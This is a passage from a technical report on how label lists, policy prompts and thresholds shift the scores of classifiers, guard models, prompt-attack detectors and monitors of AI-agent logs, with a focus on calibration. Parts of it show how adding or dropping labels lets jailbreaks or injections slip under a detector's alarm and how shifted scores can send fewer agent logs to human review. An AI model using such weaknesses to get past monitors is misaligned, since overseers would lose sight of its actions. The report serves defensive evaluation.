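| Options sorted by text | 13.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 61.1% | 59.6% |
| Average of two orders | 14.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 61.3% | 59.8% |
| One yes/no question per option | 11.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.3% | 59.5% |
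| Fine-tuning on original questions | 19.3 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Fine-tuning on regrouped questions | 10.4 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the untrained model | 9.4 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| CORE | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 67.1% | 64.6% |

CORE reduced the violation for merged options from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy over the untrained model. In all five d3 models, the violation fell to between 4.1 and 5.8 points and accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points. But the accuracy gain came from the correct answers used in training, and other methods gained more from the same questions. On the original questions, CORE was 2.5 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

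More than half of the improvement in coherence came from simply including regrouped questions in training, since the best competing method reached 9.4 points that way. CORE's targets account for the rest. Part of the remaining 5.8-point violation arises because the model's answers still depend somewhat on the order of the options. This dependence is unrelated to merging and would by itself produce a violation of 2.4 points.

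The change also affects decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the untrained model's decision about a merged option differed in 18.6% of cases from the one implied by adding its scores for the original options. With CORE, the figure was 7.4%.

CORE helped d3-lite only a little with added and dropped options. Averaging the answers over two orders of the options worked about as well and needed no training, which suggests that much of the instability came from the order. CORE helped more in d3-flash, a model ten times as large, where it reduced the violation from 6.7 to 4.0 points for added options and from 12.2 to 5.0 for dropped ones. Averaging over two orders reduced the violation for dropped options only to 10.9. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled both violations in d3-lite, so developers who fine-tune a decision model on one list of options may make its scores less stable on others.

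### Corrections without training

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen to improve calibration. It reduced d3-lite's calibration error from 5.6 to 1.9 points but left its scores for merged options almost as inconsistent as before. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average and still score merged labels too low. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option reduced the inconsistency more, to 11.6 points, but required running the model once per option.

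Another remedy is to avoid giving the model merged options. Noh and colleagues wrote a program that recognises the parts of a merged option, asks the original question and adds up the parts' scores. When they averaged the original answers over three orders, the violation was zero by construction, and d3-lite's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 63.6%. This only works if the program can identify the parts. A version that recognised "X or Y" failed on every merged option worded differently, such as "either X or Y".

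A developer who writes the label list knows which labels belong together and doesn't need such a program. If the forum wants one score for hostile messages, it can keep "threat" and "insult" as separate labels and add their scores. This is safer than offering "threat or insult" as a single label, provided the two labels don't overlap.

### Where CORE still fails

The model's average top probability on the original questions was 63.8% with CORE and 63.7% without it, so coherence didn't improve because the model became less confident. Lower confidence could have had that effect, since flat scores are highly coherent, as the dummy model in JevBench shows.

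CORE overcorrects some options. Among 2,100 merged pairs, the untrained d3-lite was off by more than 10 points in 1,013 cases, and almost always scored the merged option too low. With CORE, it made 305 such errors, but in nearly half of them it scored the merged option too high. In one question about a chart, the options "1.0" and "0.002" had a combined probability of 0.16, but "1.0 or 0.002" got 0.72. Merging these two wrong options changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

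A model's answers can also be consistent across versions of a question and still be wrong. When asked how many televisions hang on a wall, d3-lite gave "1" a probability of 0.93 both before and after training, although the only television stands on a cabinet. With CORE, it gave the merged option "1 or 3" a probability of 0.94, which is consistent with its earlier answer but also wrong.

The benefits carry over only partly to other data and wordings. After training on a different set of image questions, d3-lite still had a violation of 8.3 points on the original benchmarks. CORE's training uses only the wording "X or Y". With other wordings, the violation was about 7 points for phrases such as "any of the following" and 11.7 for "X / Y". The researchers chose CORE's settings in earlier experiments on the test questions, so the reported results may be somewhat optimistic.

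All the merged options in these tests name their parts. Noh and colleagues did not test broader names, such as "left half" for "upper left or bottom left". Label lists often use broader names. For example, a forum that merged "threat" and "insult" would probably call the new label "abuse". Even a coherent model might then give "abuse" a higher score than the sum of the two old scores, because some abuse is neither a threat nor an insult.

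## Moderation and monitoring models whose prompt lists the policies

A guard model is a language model that checks whether a message to or from an AI system breaks a safety policy. Its prompt usually contains the policies, so an operator can add or remove one without retraining the model. This resembles adding or removing a label, but it affects the score differently because most guard models have only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe".

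### From policies to a score

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for many later models. Its prompt contains a list of hazard categories, the conversation to judge and instructions for the answer. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also names the violated categories on the basis of that list. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories, according to *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026).

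The first word can also serve as a score. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a softmax to the logits of the two possible first words. For example, logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.0 for "safe" give "unsafe" a score of 0.73.

Adding a fifteenth hazard category doesn't shrink the score the way an extra label would, because the categories are not labels in this softmax. In effect, the list is part of the definition of "unsafe". The model reads the list before it answers, so the list can still affect the score, but only by changing the two logits.

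Some guard models also have to pick a single category. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as returning a verdict and, if the text is unsafe, one category from the list. If a message is both a threat and hate speech, the model can report only one of them, so an operator who counts reported threats may see fewer after adding a hate speech category.

### Edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not

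A rule change should change the verdict only on the messages it affects. If the forum from the earlier examples starts to allow threats quoted in news reports, a message that quotes one should go from unsafe to safe. If the forum instead adds a rule against selling counterfeit medicine, the verdict on that message should stay the same.

A message is unsafe if it breaks at least one rule on the list, so adding a rule can't make it less likely to be unsafe. The new rule can raise that probability by at most the probability that the message breaks the new rule. For example, if a threat scores 0.60 under the old list and has a 0.01 chance of breaking a new rule against offering counterfeit medicine, its new score should be between 0.60 and 0.61.

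A guard model can violate this condition in two ways. If the extra rule interferes with how the model applies the original one, the threat's score may fall below 0.60 and may no longer reach a flagging threshold. If a longer list of prohibitions raises the model's scores in general, the score may rise well above 0.61. The condition doesn't apply when the new rule creates an exception to an old one, because such a rule is meant to lower some scores.

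### An alarm that depends on the label list

Some detectors divide their score among several kinds of attack, which brings back the problem of a shared total. Suppose a detector has three labels: "jailbreak" for a message written to make an AI system ignore its safety rules, "injection" for an instruction hidden in a document or web page that the system reads, and "benign" for everything else. The detector raises an alarm if either attack label scores above 0.5.

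The table shows invented scores for one message under four lists, assuming the logits stay the same. The added label in the last row has the same logit as "jailbreak".

| Labels | jailbreak | injection | benign | Attack labels together | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| "injection" dropped | 0.75 | – | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
| "jailbreak" dropped | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | yes |
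| "role-play attack" added | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |

With all three labels, the message raises no alarm because neither attack label reaches the threshold, although together they hold 0.85 of the probability. Dropping "injection" divides the other scores by 0.60 and lifts "jailbreak" to 0.75, which sets off the alarm. Adding a third kind of attack instead raises the total probability on attacks but pushes each attack label further below the threshold. A safety team that lists more kinds of attack may therefore catch fewer attacks.

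Dropping a label can also make a model miss an attack. Suppose another message scores 0.02 for "jailbreak", 0.95 for "injection" and 0.03 for "benign". Without the "injection" label, the same message scores 0.40 for "jailbreak" and 0.60 for "benign", so the model classifies the attack as benign.

No single new threshold would restore the old decisions, because the effect of the edit depends on each message's old "injection" score. A message that scored 0.40 for "injection" now needs an old "jailbreak" score of only 0.30 to pass the 0.5 threshold, while a message that scored zero for "injection" still needs 0.50.

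Setting the threshold on the sum of the attack scores works better here. The sum still varies across the four lists, from 0.73 to 0.90, but it stays well above 0.5. Switching to the sum requires a new threshold, however. A harmless message that scores 0.20 for "jailbreak", 0.35 for "injection" and 0.45 for "benign" is not flagged under the old rule, but its attack scores add up to 0.55.

Meta reduced the labels in its Prompt Guard detector from three to two. The first version, a small classifier from 2024, used "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". Its 2025 successor, Llama Prompt Guard 2, uses only "benign" and "malicious". Meta explained in the model card that it had dropped the separate injection label because detecting text that might unintentionally divert a model had proved too broad a goal to be useful.

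That reason is about what the label covered, not how the scores were divided. Meta also trained a new model, so renormalising the old scores would not predict the new ones. Text the first version counted as an injection may now count as benign. A developer who had set a threshold for "jailbreak" therefore needs to test examples to choose a new one for "malicious".

### One category per run

An operator can avoid any influence between categories by putting only one in the prompt. Inan, Upasani and colleagues, who introduced Llama Guard in 2023, did this to measure how well it recognised each category. In each test, they instructed the model to call a text unsafe if it violated one particular category, and used the probability of "unsafe" as that category's score. They counted texts that violated only other categories as negatives.

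Testing with one category in the prompt at a time is demanding, because the model has to call hate speech "safe" when the only category listed is about weapons. It also takes one run per category, or 14 for Llama Guard 3's full list.

False alarms also accumulate across runs. If each category wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, 13% of harmless messages get at least one flag with 14 categories, and 26% do with 30. Adding an irrelevant category leaves the other scores unchanged but adds false alarms, so an operator who wants a constant alarm rate has to raise the thresholds as the list grows.

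### Several policies in one run

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight guard models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional moderation classifiers, which have to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, advertises "reasoned decisions, not just scores". A developer who uses only the verdict has no threshold to adjust, so any effect of the policy list appears as a changed decision.

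OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of these models with several policies in the prompt at once. A text counted as correct only if the model gave the right label for every policy.

| Share of texts with every policy right | General model (gpt-oss) | Guard model trained from it (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger version | 32.5% | 46.3% |
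| Smaller version | 32.1% | 43.6% |

Training for policy judgments helped, since both safeguard models beat the general models they came from by more than 11 percentage points. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard model, did best with 52.2%, while the general model gpt-5-thinking reached 43.2%. But the results can't show whether the policies interfered with each other, because the score depends heavily on how many policies each prompt contained, and OpenAI does not state that number. If errors are independent, a score of 46.3% implies 68% accuracy per policy with two policies, 86% with five and 93% with ten.

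A run on the same texts with one policy at a time is missing. Combining the verdicts from that run would give a score comparable to the 46.3%. If the combined score were higher, the difference would measure how much accuracy the model loses by reading the policies together. Without that run, we can't rule out that the low score comes entirely from the difficulty of getting many separate judgments right.

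For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI's own systems first run small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, and send only that content to Safety Reasoner. If an operator with such a system adds a policy on a new subject, the guard model may never receive the texts that violate it, because the first classifiers were not trained to detect them.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions to try to make a guard model judge each policy separately. The model, developed at the bank Capital One, receives a numbered list of policies and returns "Violation" or "Compliance" for each. Its prompt includes an instruction to evaluate the input against "each numbered policy independently". When the model explains its reasoning, it must also treat each policy in isolation.

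The model still reads the whole list before it answers, and it writes the verdicts one after another. The verdict on the third policy can therefore depend on the other policies and on the first two verdicts, even if the prompt instructs otherwise. Training should make the model somewhat more likely to follow that instruction. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used lists of varying length, averaging five to six policies, that mixed policies relevant to a text with ones written for other categories. A second model checked that the example reasoning for each policy relied on that policy alone.

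On policies from categories absent from its training data, AdaGuard's F1 was 0.88 for whether a text violated any policy on the list, but 0.80 for the individual policies. The first measure is more lenient because it gives the model credit for flagging a violating text even if it reports the wrong policy. For policies that Kazemi Rad and colleagues rated as difficult, F1 was only about 0.64.

On the same lenient measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 0.87 on these data, far above its 43.6% in OpenAI's stricter test on other texts. Much of that gap probably reflects the scoring method, so a high F1 for flagging texts doesn't show that a model can tell several policies apart. Kazemi Rad and colleagues' main results don't compare a policy's verdict within a list with its verdict alone, so they don't show how well the instruction works.

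### Rules that come and go

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a guard model follows the rules currently in its prompt. The SingGuard model, from the Chinese company Ant Group, judges images as well as text, and an operator can replace its default list of hazard categories at any time. In training, the same content appeared with the full list, part of it, a single relevant or irrelevant rule, or rewritten rules, and the correct label depended on the rules shown.

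The test has four kinds of case. Each prompt contains two to four rules that do not fit the content, and half the cases also include a new rule that does fit. The table compares SingGuard's slower mode, which reasons through the rules, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from Alibaba.

| Content under the default rules | Rules in the prompt | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
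| Unsafe | One fits, the others don't | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | None fits | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | None fits | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | One fits, the others don't | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard recognised violations of the new rules much more often than the general model did, with only slightly more false alarms. But it still missed 43% of violations when the content would have been safe under its default rules.

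Removing a category from the prompt does not fully stop the model from flagging that kind of content. In the two middle rows, where none of the listed rules fits, SingGuard wrongly flagged 8.4% of the content that was safe under the default rules and 27.8% of the content that was unsafe under them. This is likely because the model learned in training to treat certain content as harmful and continues to do so when no rule forbids it. An operator who deletes a category to allow such content should expect some of it to be flagged anyway.

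Training can also make a model less flexible in this way. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained their model on 167 policies from 19 lists and showed it only a sample of each list, so that it could not memorise one fixed set. But they always kept the correct category in the sample, and sometimes added one called "others". If harmful texts always appear with a matching rule, a model is not trained to call a text safe when the rule it breaks is missing.

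Every case in SingGuard's test includes irrelevant rules, and Bai and colleagues did not repeat the test without them. A missed violation may result from the irrelevant rules or from the model misinterpreting the relevant one, so the accuracy figures don't measure the effect of adding a rule.

### Keeping the rules apart inside the model

Bai and colleagues do report such an effect from practice. They found that checking content against each category separately was more reliable than putting all the categories in one prompt, where unrelated rules weakened the evidence and caused missed violations. They give no accuracy figures for this comparison.

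Bai and colleagues' solution changes which parts of the prompt the model can use. A language model normally processes each word with access to all the words before it, so rules that come first can affect how the model represents the message as well as how it reaches a verdict. Bai and colleagues put the message first and block the connections between rules, so each rule and its verdict can draw on the message but not on any other rule. The model also numbers the words of every rule as if that rule came directly after the message, so a rule's place in the list makes no difference.

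This gives each rule nearly the same verdict as a separate run, but the model processes the message only once. With 30 rules, it made the smallest SingGuard model more than five times as fast. Unlike AdaGuard's instruction, the method's design prevents rules from influencing one another. However, false alarms still accumulate with the number of rules, as they do in separate runs, and a rule can't refer to an exception in another rule.

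None of the main results in these guard-model studies measures how far an irrelevant category moves the probability of "unsafe". Rajput and colleagues found shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats in a prompted Qwen model, but that model was choosing among the listed options. A guard model still chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" when a category is added, and only the description of "unsafe" gets longer. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger than in the Qwen model.

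The measurement would be simple for any guard model whose logits are available. A researcher could run the same messages with the original list and then with one irrelevant category added, and compare the log-odds of "unsafe" versus "safe" between the two runs. A third run, with neutral text of the same length in place of the added category, would show whether any shift came from the category or from the longer prompt. Placing the category at different points in the list would separate the effect of its content from the effect of its position.

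In SingGuard's hybrid mode, the model calculates the probability of its first verdict and continues to reason only if that probability is too low. An irrelevant rule that raised that probability could therefore cause the model to skip reasoning that would have corrected a mistake.

### Changing the threshold instead of the rules

Many policy changes affect only how strict a platform is. One community may allow mild insults that another removes. An operator could rewrite the policy for each community, but every rewrite changes the prompt and may shift scores in unintended ways. Ding and colleagues propose keeping the prompt the same and adjusting the threshold instead.

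The FlexGuard model returns a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. Its instructions divide the scale into five severity levels of 20 points each. A strict platform flags everything from 20 upwards, a moderate one from 40 and a loose one from 60. If a platform has labelled examples, it can instead try every threshold and keep the one that gives the best F1.

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on ratings from another language model, which scored texts according to written guidelines. Some of these ratings contradicted the original safe or unsafe labels, so they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 40 for safe texts and from 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A rating of 50 became 20 for a safe text and 70 for an unsafe one. They call the resulting scores calibrated, meaning that the scores agree with the labels, not that 70% of texts with a score of 70 are harmful.

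The researchers compared FlexGuard with other guard models on 2,000 user prompts that people had sorted into the five levels. Half the prompts were harmless, and the rest were split equally among the other four levels. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each model at each level of strictness. The table gives the models' F1 scores and the score a program would get by flagging every prompt.

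| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that count as unsafe | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Flagging every prompt | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.400 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.830 | 0.752 | 0.671 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.766 |
| FlexGuard, refitted thresholds | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.783 |

Llama Guard 3's strict score is exactly the same as that of a program that flags everything. The best threshold on the labelled examples was probably so low that nearly every prompt scored above it. Refitting a threshold can't help if the scores don't separate mild violations from harmless texts, and training a model only to output "safe" or "unsafe" does little to encourage that separation.

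Ding and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3Guard's F1 falls by 19.2% from the strict to the loose setting. Part of this fall is expected, because unsafe prompts are rarer in the loose setting and F1 tends to be lower for rarer categories. A classifier that flags everything would see its F1 fall by 40% between the same two settings. FlexGuard still has a large advantage in the loose setting, where its F1 is 0.11 higher than Qwen3Guard's.

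This approach helps a platform change how strictly it moderates, but not add a new kind of violation, because FlexGuard's seven risk categories and their severity levels are written into its instructions. Ding and colleagues did not test how changing those categories affects the scores.

### Alarm rates under different lists

Operators often compare guard models by how many messages they flag and how many of those flags are right. Wróbel and colleagues did this with 3,000 random prompts that Polish users sent to language models. Their model, Bielik Guard, has five fixed categories with a separate yes/no output for each. The other models used their own category lists. A prompt counted as flagged if it triggered any category, and human annotators judged each model's flags by that model's definitions.

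The percentages in the table are theirs. The numbers of correct flags follow from them.

| Model | Categories | Prompts flagged | Precision | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 5 | 2.8% | 77.7% | 66 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 15 (one of them "safe") | 6.9% | 31.6% | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 | 10.8% | 13.6% | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 14 | 17.9% | 7.8% | 42 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9 | 19.4% | 11.4% | 66 |

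Bielik Guard is much more precise, but the models had different tasks. Bielik Guard's list leaves out disinformation, copyright violations and attempts to manipulate a model, partly because these are hard to judge from a short text. A model that has to detect them faces harder decisions. The 66 correct flags from Bielik Guard and the 66 from Qwen3Guard may also be largely different prompts, because the two sets follow different definitions of harm.

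A model's measured precision depends on which policies count as violations. Suppose a model flags 12 of 100 prompts, and ten of the 12 violate a broad list of policies but only four violate a narrow one. Its precision is 83% under the broad list and 33% under the narrow one. Flagging more prompts is not by itself a fault, because a perfect model for the broad list would also flag more than a perfect model for the narrow list.

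Wróbel and colleagues rightly argue that each precision figure is still meaningful on its own. More than 92% of the prompts that the smaller Llama Guard model flagged were harmless by the model's own definitions, which would be a serious problem for a Polish service. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference between models comes from their quality and how much from their lists. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing all the models on one fixed list.

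The comparison also leaves out missed violations, because annotators checked only prompts that at least one model had flagged. This matters because a higher threshold can improve precision while missing more violations. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the smaller Bielik Guard model, the developers corrected the threshold for the crime category but kept the same list of categories. On the 3,000 prompts, false alarms fell from 36 to 19 and correct flags from 74 to 66. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, almost all about crime, the share of violations that the model found fell from 70% to 56%.

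### Scores for the logs of AI agents

Similar models can monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software. The monitor reads a log of the agent's actions and returns a suspicion score, and a person reviews any log that scores above a threshold. If the monitor's prompt lists kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting records or copying passwords, the score may depend on that list, just as a guard model's does.

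Thresholds for such monitors often have to fit a fixed amount of review time. Suppose a company has 10,000 logs a day and can review 100, so it sets the threshold at 0.90, which 100 logs normally exceed. It then adds a policy to the list, and the log-odds of every score rise by 0.3 nats. Logs that used to score above 0.87 now pass the threshold, and the reviewers get more logs than they can handle. If the log-odds instead fall by 0.3 nats, only logs that used to score above about 0.92 reach a reviewer.

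Reviewing the 100 highest-scoring logs each day, whatever their scores, would keep the workload constant and cancel out a shift that affects every log equally. It would not correct uneven shifts, which change the order of the logs, and it would send only 100 logs for review on a day when 300 deserved it. A company that edits the policy list can check for both kinds of shift by running the new prompt on stored logs, including some with known misbehaviour, before it relies on the old threshold.

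## One yes/no score per label, and how to calibrate it

A guard model that takes its policies from the prompt is flexible, but each policy can affect the verdict on another. A fixed list of categories with a separate yes/no output for each, as in Bielik Guard, removes most of this effect. The developer still has to find out what a score of 0.7 means and where to put the threshold.

### OpenAI's Moderation API

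OpenAI's Moderation API is a free service that scores text and images for harmful content. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists the API's 13 categories, including "harassment", "harassment/threatening" and "self-harm/instructions". Each category gets its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores don't have to add up to one.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described an early version in 2022, a GPT language model with a separate small output network, or head, for each category. OpenAI has since replaced that model with one based on GPT-4o, whose internal design may differ.

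Callers can't add categories to the API. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *OpenGuardrails* that callers also can't set its sensitivity or check only some categories, so they have to apply their own thresholds to the scores afterwards. Wang and Li's guard model accepts a list of categories and a threshold with every request. It adjusts its prompt to the list and returns one probability of "unsafe", so users gain flexibility but lose the guarantee that the categories don't affect each other.

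### How a binary head works

The shared part of such a model, the encoder, turns a message into a vector *h*. In the simplest design, the head for "threat" multiplies this vector by its own weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

logit = *w* · *h* + *b*

A sigmoid turns the logit into a score *p*. For training, people mark each example yes or no for every category. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is no. If 70% of a group of similar messages are threats, the average penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.7. After this training, a logit of zero, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5, therefore means that yes and no are equally likely. However, these odds are those in the training data.

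A new head for "intimidation" has its own weights and constant. If the developer leaves the encoder and the old heads unchanged, the score for "threat" stays the same. A separate model is even safer because it can't affect the other scores. OpenAI offers one for images of child sexual abuse.

The guarantee no longer holds if the developer retrains the encoder along with the new head. Suppose *h* is (1.0, 2.0), and the head for "threat" has weights of (0.5, 0.8) and a constant of −1.6. The logit is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. If retraining changes *h* to (0.8, 1.6), the logit falls to 0.08 and the score to 0.52, even if the "threat" head stays the same. A forum with a threshold of 0.6 would no longer hide the message.

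Models that read all the labels together are another exception. GLiClass, a family of small encoders, processes the text and all the candidate labels in one pass. Even if a sigmoid then scores each label separately, each label's logit can depend on the whole list. If adding a new label lowers an existing label's logit from 0.2 to −0.2, the existing label's score falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Developers can check for this by scoring a label alone and then in a list.

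Software can also reintroduce dependence on the set of labels after the model has returned its scores. *OpenAI moderation guardrail* describes a Mozilla.ai tool that blocks content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. If OpenAI added a 14th category and left the other scores unchanged, the highest score could rise but not fall, so the tool might block more content.

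### When the model changes

OpenAI has changed what its scores mean. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, appears to quote older documentation saying that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, which introduced the current model, says the scores now represent the probability of a violation. Thresholds set with one model should therefore work very similarly with later ones. But OpenAI's API guide has warned that the company plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

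The warning is justified even if every new model is perfectly calibrated, because calibration doesn't fix how many messages score above a threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are threats. One model gives 200 messages a score of 0.5 and the rest zero, and 100 of the 200 are threats. A better model gives 125 messages a score of 0.8 and the rest zero, and 100 of the 125 are threats. Both models are calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.6, the first flags nothing and the second flags 125 messages.

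Developers can avoid unexpected score changes by requesting a dated version instead of "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* names one such version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Before switching to another version, developers can run both on stored messages and choose a new threshold.

OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, recommends starting with the API's yes/no flag and using the scores for logging, routing and human review. A user argues in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* that the thresholds behind the flags are unpublished and are not 0.5. If so, developers can't reproduce the flags from the scores and should test the flags separately when the model changes.

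### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration converts a model's scores into better probabilities without changing the model. It requires human-labelled messages that were not used to train the model. The three usual methods differ in how much they can change the scores.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. A score of 0.5 doesn't change, because its logit is zero.

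Platt scaling replaces each logit *z* with *az* + *b*. The slope *a* scales the logits, as a temperature does, and the constant *b* shifts them all up or down. Both can be fitted by minimising the penalty used in training.

Isotonic regression fits a curve that can have any shape as long as it never falls. It merges neighbouring groups of messages whose frequencies are in the wrong order.

Suppose the forum from the earlier examples labels 400 messages, 100 at each of four scores.

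| Raw score | Threats per 100 messages | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.88 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The logits of the raw scores are −2, 0, 2 and 4. The expected calibration error is about 22 percentage points, mostly because the three higher scores are much too high. The best temperature, 3.3, reduces the error only to 16 points. It can't change the score of 0.50, and it raises the lowest score, which was already correct.

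Platt scaling with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 turns the logits into −2, −1, 0 and 1, which correspond to the observed frequencies. A raw score of 0.88 therefore means even odds. A moderator who wants to hide messages that are more likely threats than not can do so by setting the threshold at 0.88 on the raw scale.

Isotonic regression would also match these frequencies, since they already rise with the score. If 30 of the messages at 0.50 had been threats but only 26 of those at 0.88, it would have given both groups 0.28, and a threshold could no longer separate them. The method can correct errors of any shape, but it needs more labelled messages than the other two because it can fit random variation.

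Developers with few labelled examples can use each one for both training and calibration. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) split its training data into five parts, trained a model on four and fitted Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the fifth. It repeated this with each part held out in turn, then averaged the five calibrated models.

A single temperature is sometimes enough to calibrate a yes/no score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard model that checks a chatbot's answers. It compares an answer's vector with learned reference vectors for safe and harmful content, and a sigmoid turns the difference into one score. One temperature reduced ResponseGuard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. A temperature can't move the midpoint, so the midpoint must have been roughly right and the scores spread too widely or too narrowly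 around it.

### What recalibration cannot fix

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope never change which of two messages scores higher, so they can't correct a model that gives different scores to messages with the same meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model rated one polite refusal 0.98 safe and another 0.41. Temperature scaling would leave the second refusal below 0.5 at any temperature.

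Pinneri and Louizos instead trained six guard models to give paraphrases of an answer similar scores, without using any new human labels. Calibration error fell by up to 40%, about as much as with temperature scaling. The models' verdicts also became more consistent across paraphrases. In the larger Llama Guard 3 model, the average share of answers for which a paraphrase reversed the verdict fell from 45% to 25%.

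Recalibration also cannot correct a model's interpretation of a label. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on a dataset of hateful posts. Annotators had applied the label "Incitement to Violence" to 150 posts, including posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and chose it for 85 posts. Adjusting the scores could raise that number to 150, but the added posts would not necessarily be ones the annotators had given that label.

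### A threshold from a false-positive budget

Developers can set a threshold without calibrated scores if they know how many false alarms they can accept. Suppose the forum is willing to hide 1% of harmless messages by mistake. It takes 2,000 messages that people have judged harmless, sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the 21st-highest score, so that 20 messages, or 1%, score above it. The true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.5%, because the estimate rests on only those 20 messages.

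This method uses only the order of the scores, so applying temperature or Platt scaling first would change the threshold but not which messages are flagged.

With more categories, each one must flag a smaller share of harmless messages. If the forum uses 13 categories and wants to flag at most 1% of harmless messages in total, it can let each category flag about 0.08%. That is fewer than two of the 2,000 messages, so the forum would need tens of thousands of harmless messages to set the thresholds reliably.

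Checking the same answer repeatedly also uses up the budget. ResponseGuard can check an answer after every sentence while a chatbot is still writing it. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Developers who use it this way should set the budget per answer, not per sentence.

Small budgets also require scores with enough distinct values. Suppose 3% of harmless messages and most harmful ones score exactly 1.00. A threshold must either flag every message at 1.00, including three times as many harmless ones as a 1% budget allows, or flag none of them and miss most of the harmful ones.

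Na found this problem in a guard model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches). This is probably because the verdict is almost certain once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, so its probability contains little information about how close the case was.

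Running the reasoning several times and counting the "harmful" verdicts would probably not help much. Two runs on the same text agreed 97.5% of the time in Na's tests, so most scores would still be zero or one. Na does not report ResponseGuard's recall at the same false-positive rate, so the test shows a weakness of polarised scores but not how much better smoother scores would do.

### When violations become rarer

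A score can lose its calibration even if the model and the list of labels stay the same. Suppose 10% of the forum's messages are threats, and 70% of those that score 0.70 are threats. The forum then bans its most abusive users, and the share of threats falls to 1%. If the remaining threats resemble the old ones, the odds for every score change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new share's odds ÷ old share's odds)

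When threats fall from 10% to 1% of messages, their odds fall from 0.111 to 0.0101, a factor of 0.091. A score of 0.70 means odds of 2.33, and multiplying by that factor gives new odds of 0.212, so only 17.5% of messages that score 0.70 are now threats. On the log-odds scale, every score is 2.4 nats too high. Platt scaling can correct this with a new constant *b*, but temperature scaling can't.

When threats become rarer, the forum still flags the same share of harmless messages, but a larger share of its flags are wrong. If it flags 80% of threats and 1% of harmless messages, about 90% of its flags are correct when 10% of messages are threats, but only about 45% are correct when 1% of messages are threats.

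The assumption about frequency is explicit in the design of *LLaDA-Guard*. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built this guard model on a language model that fills in hidden words. The guard hides some of the words in a message and measures the log-probability it gives them when told that the message is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The difference between the two is the logit, which a sigmoid turns into a score.

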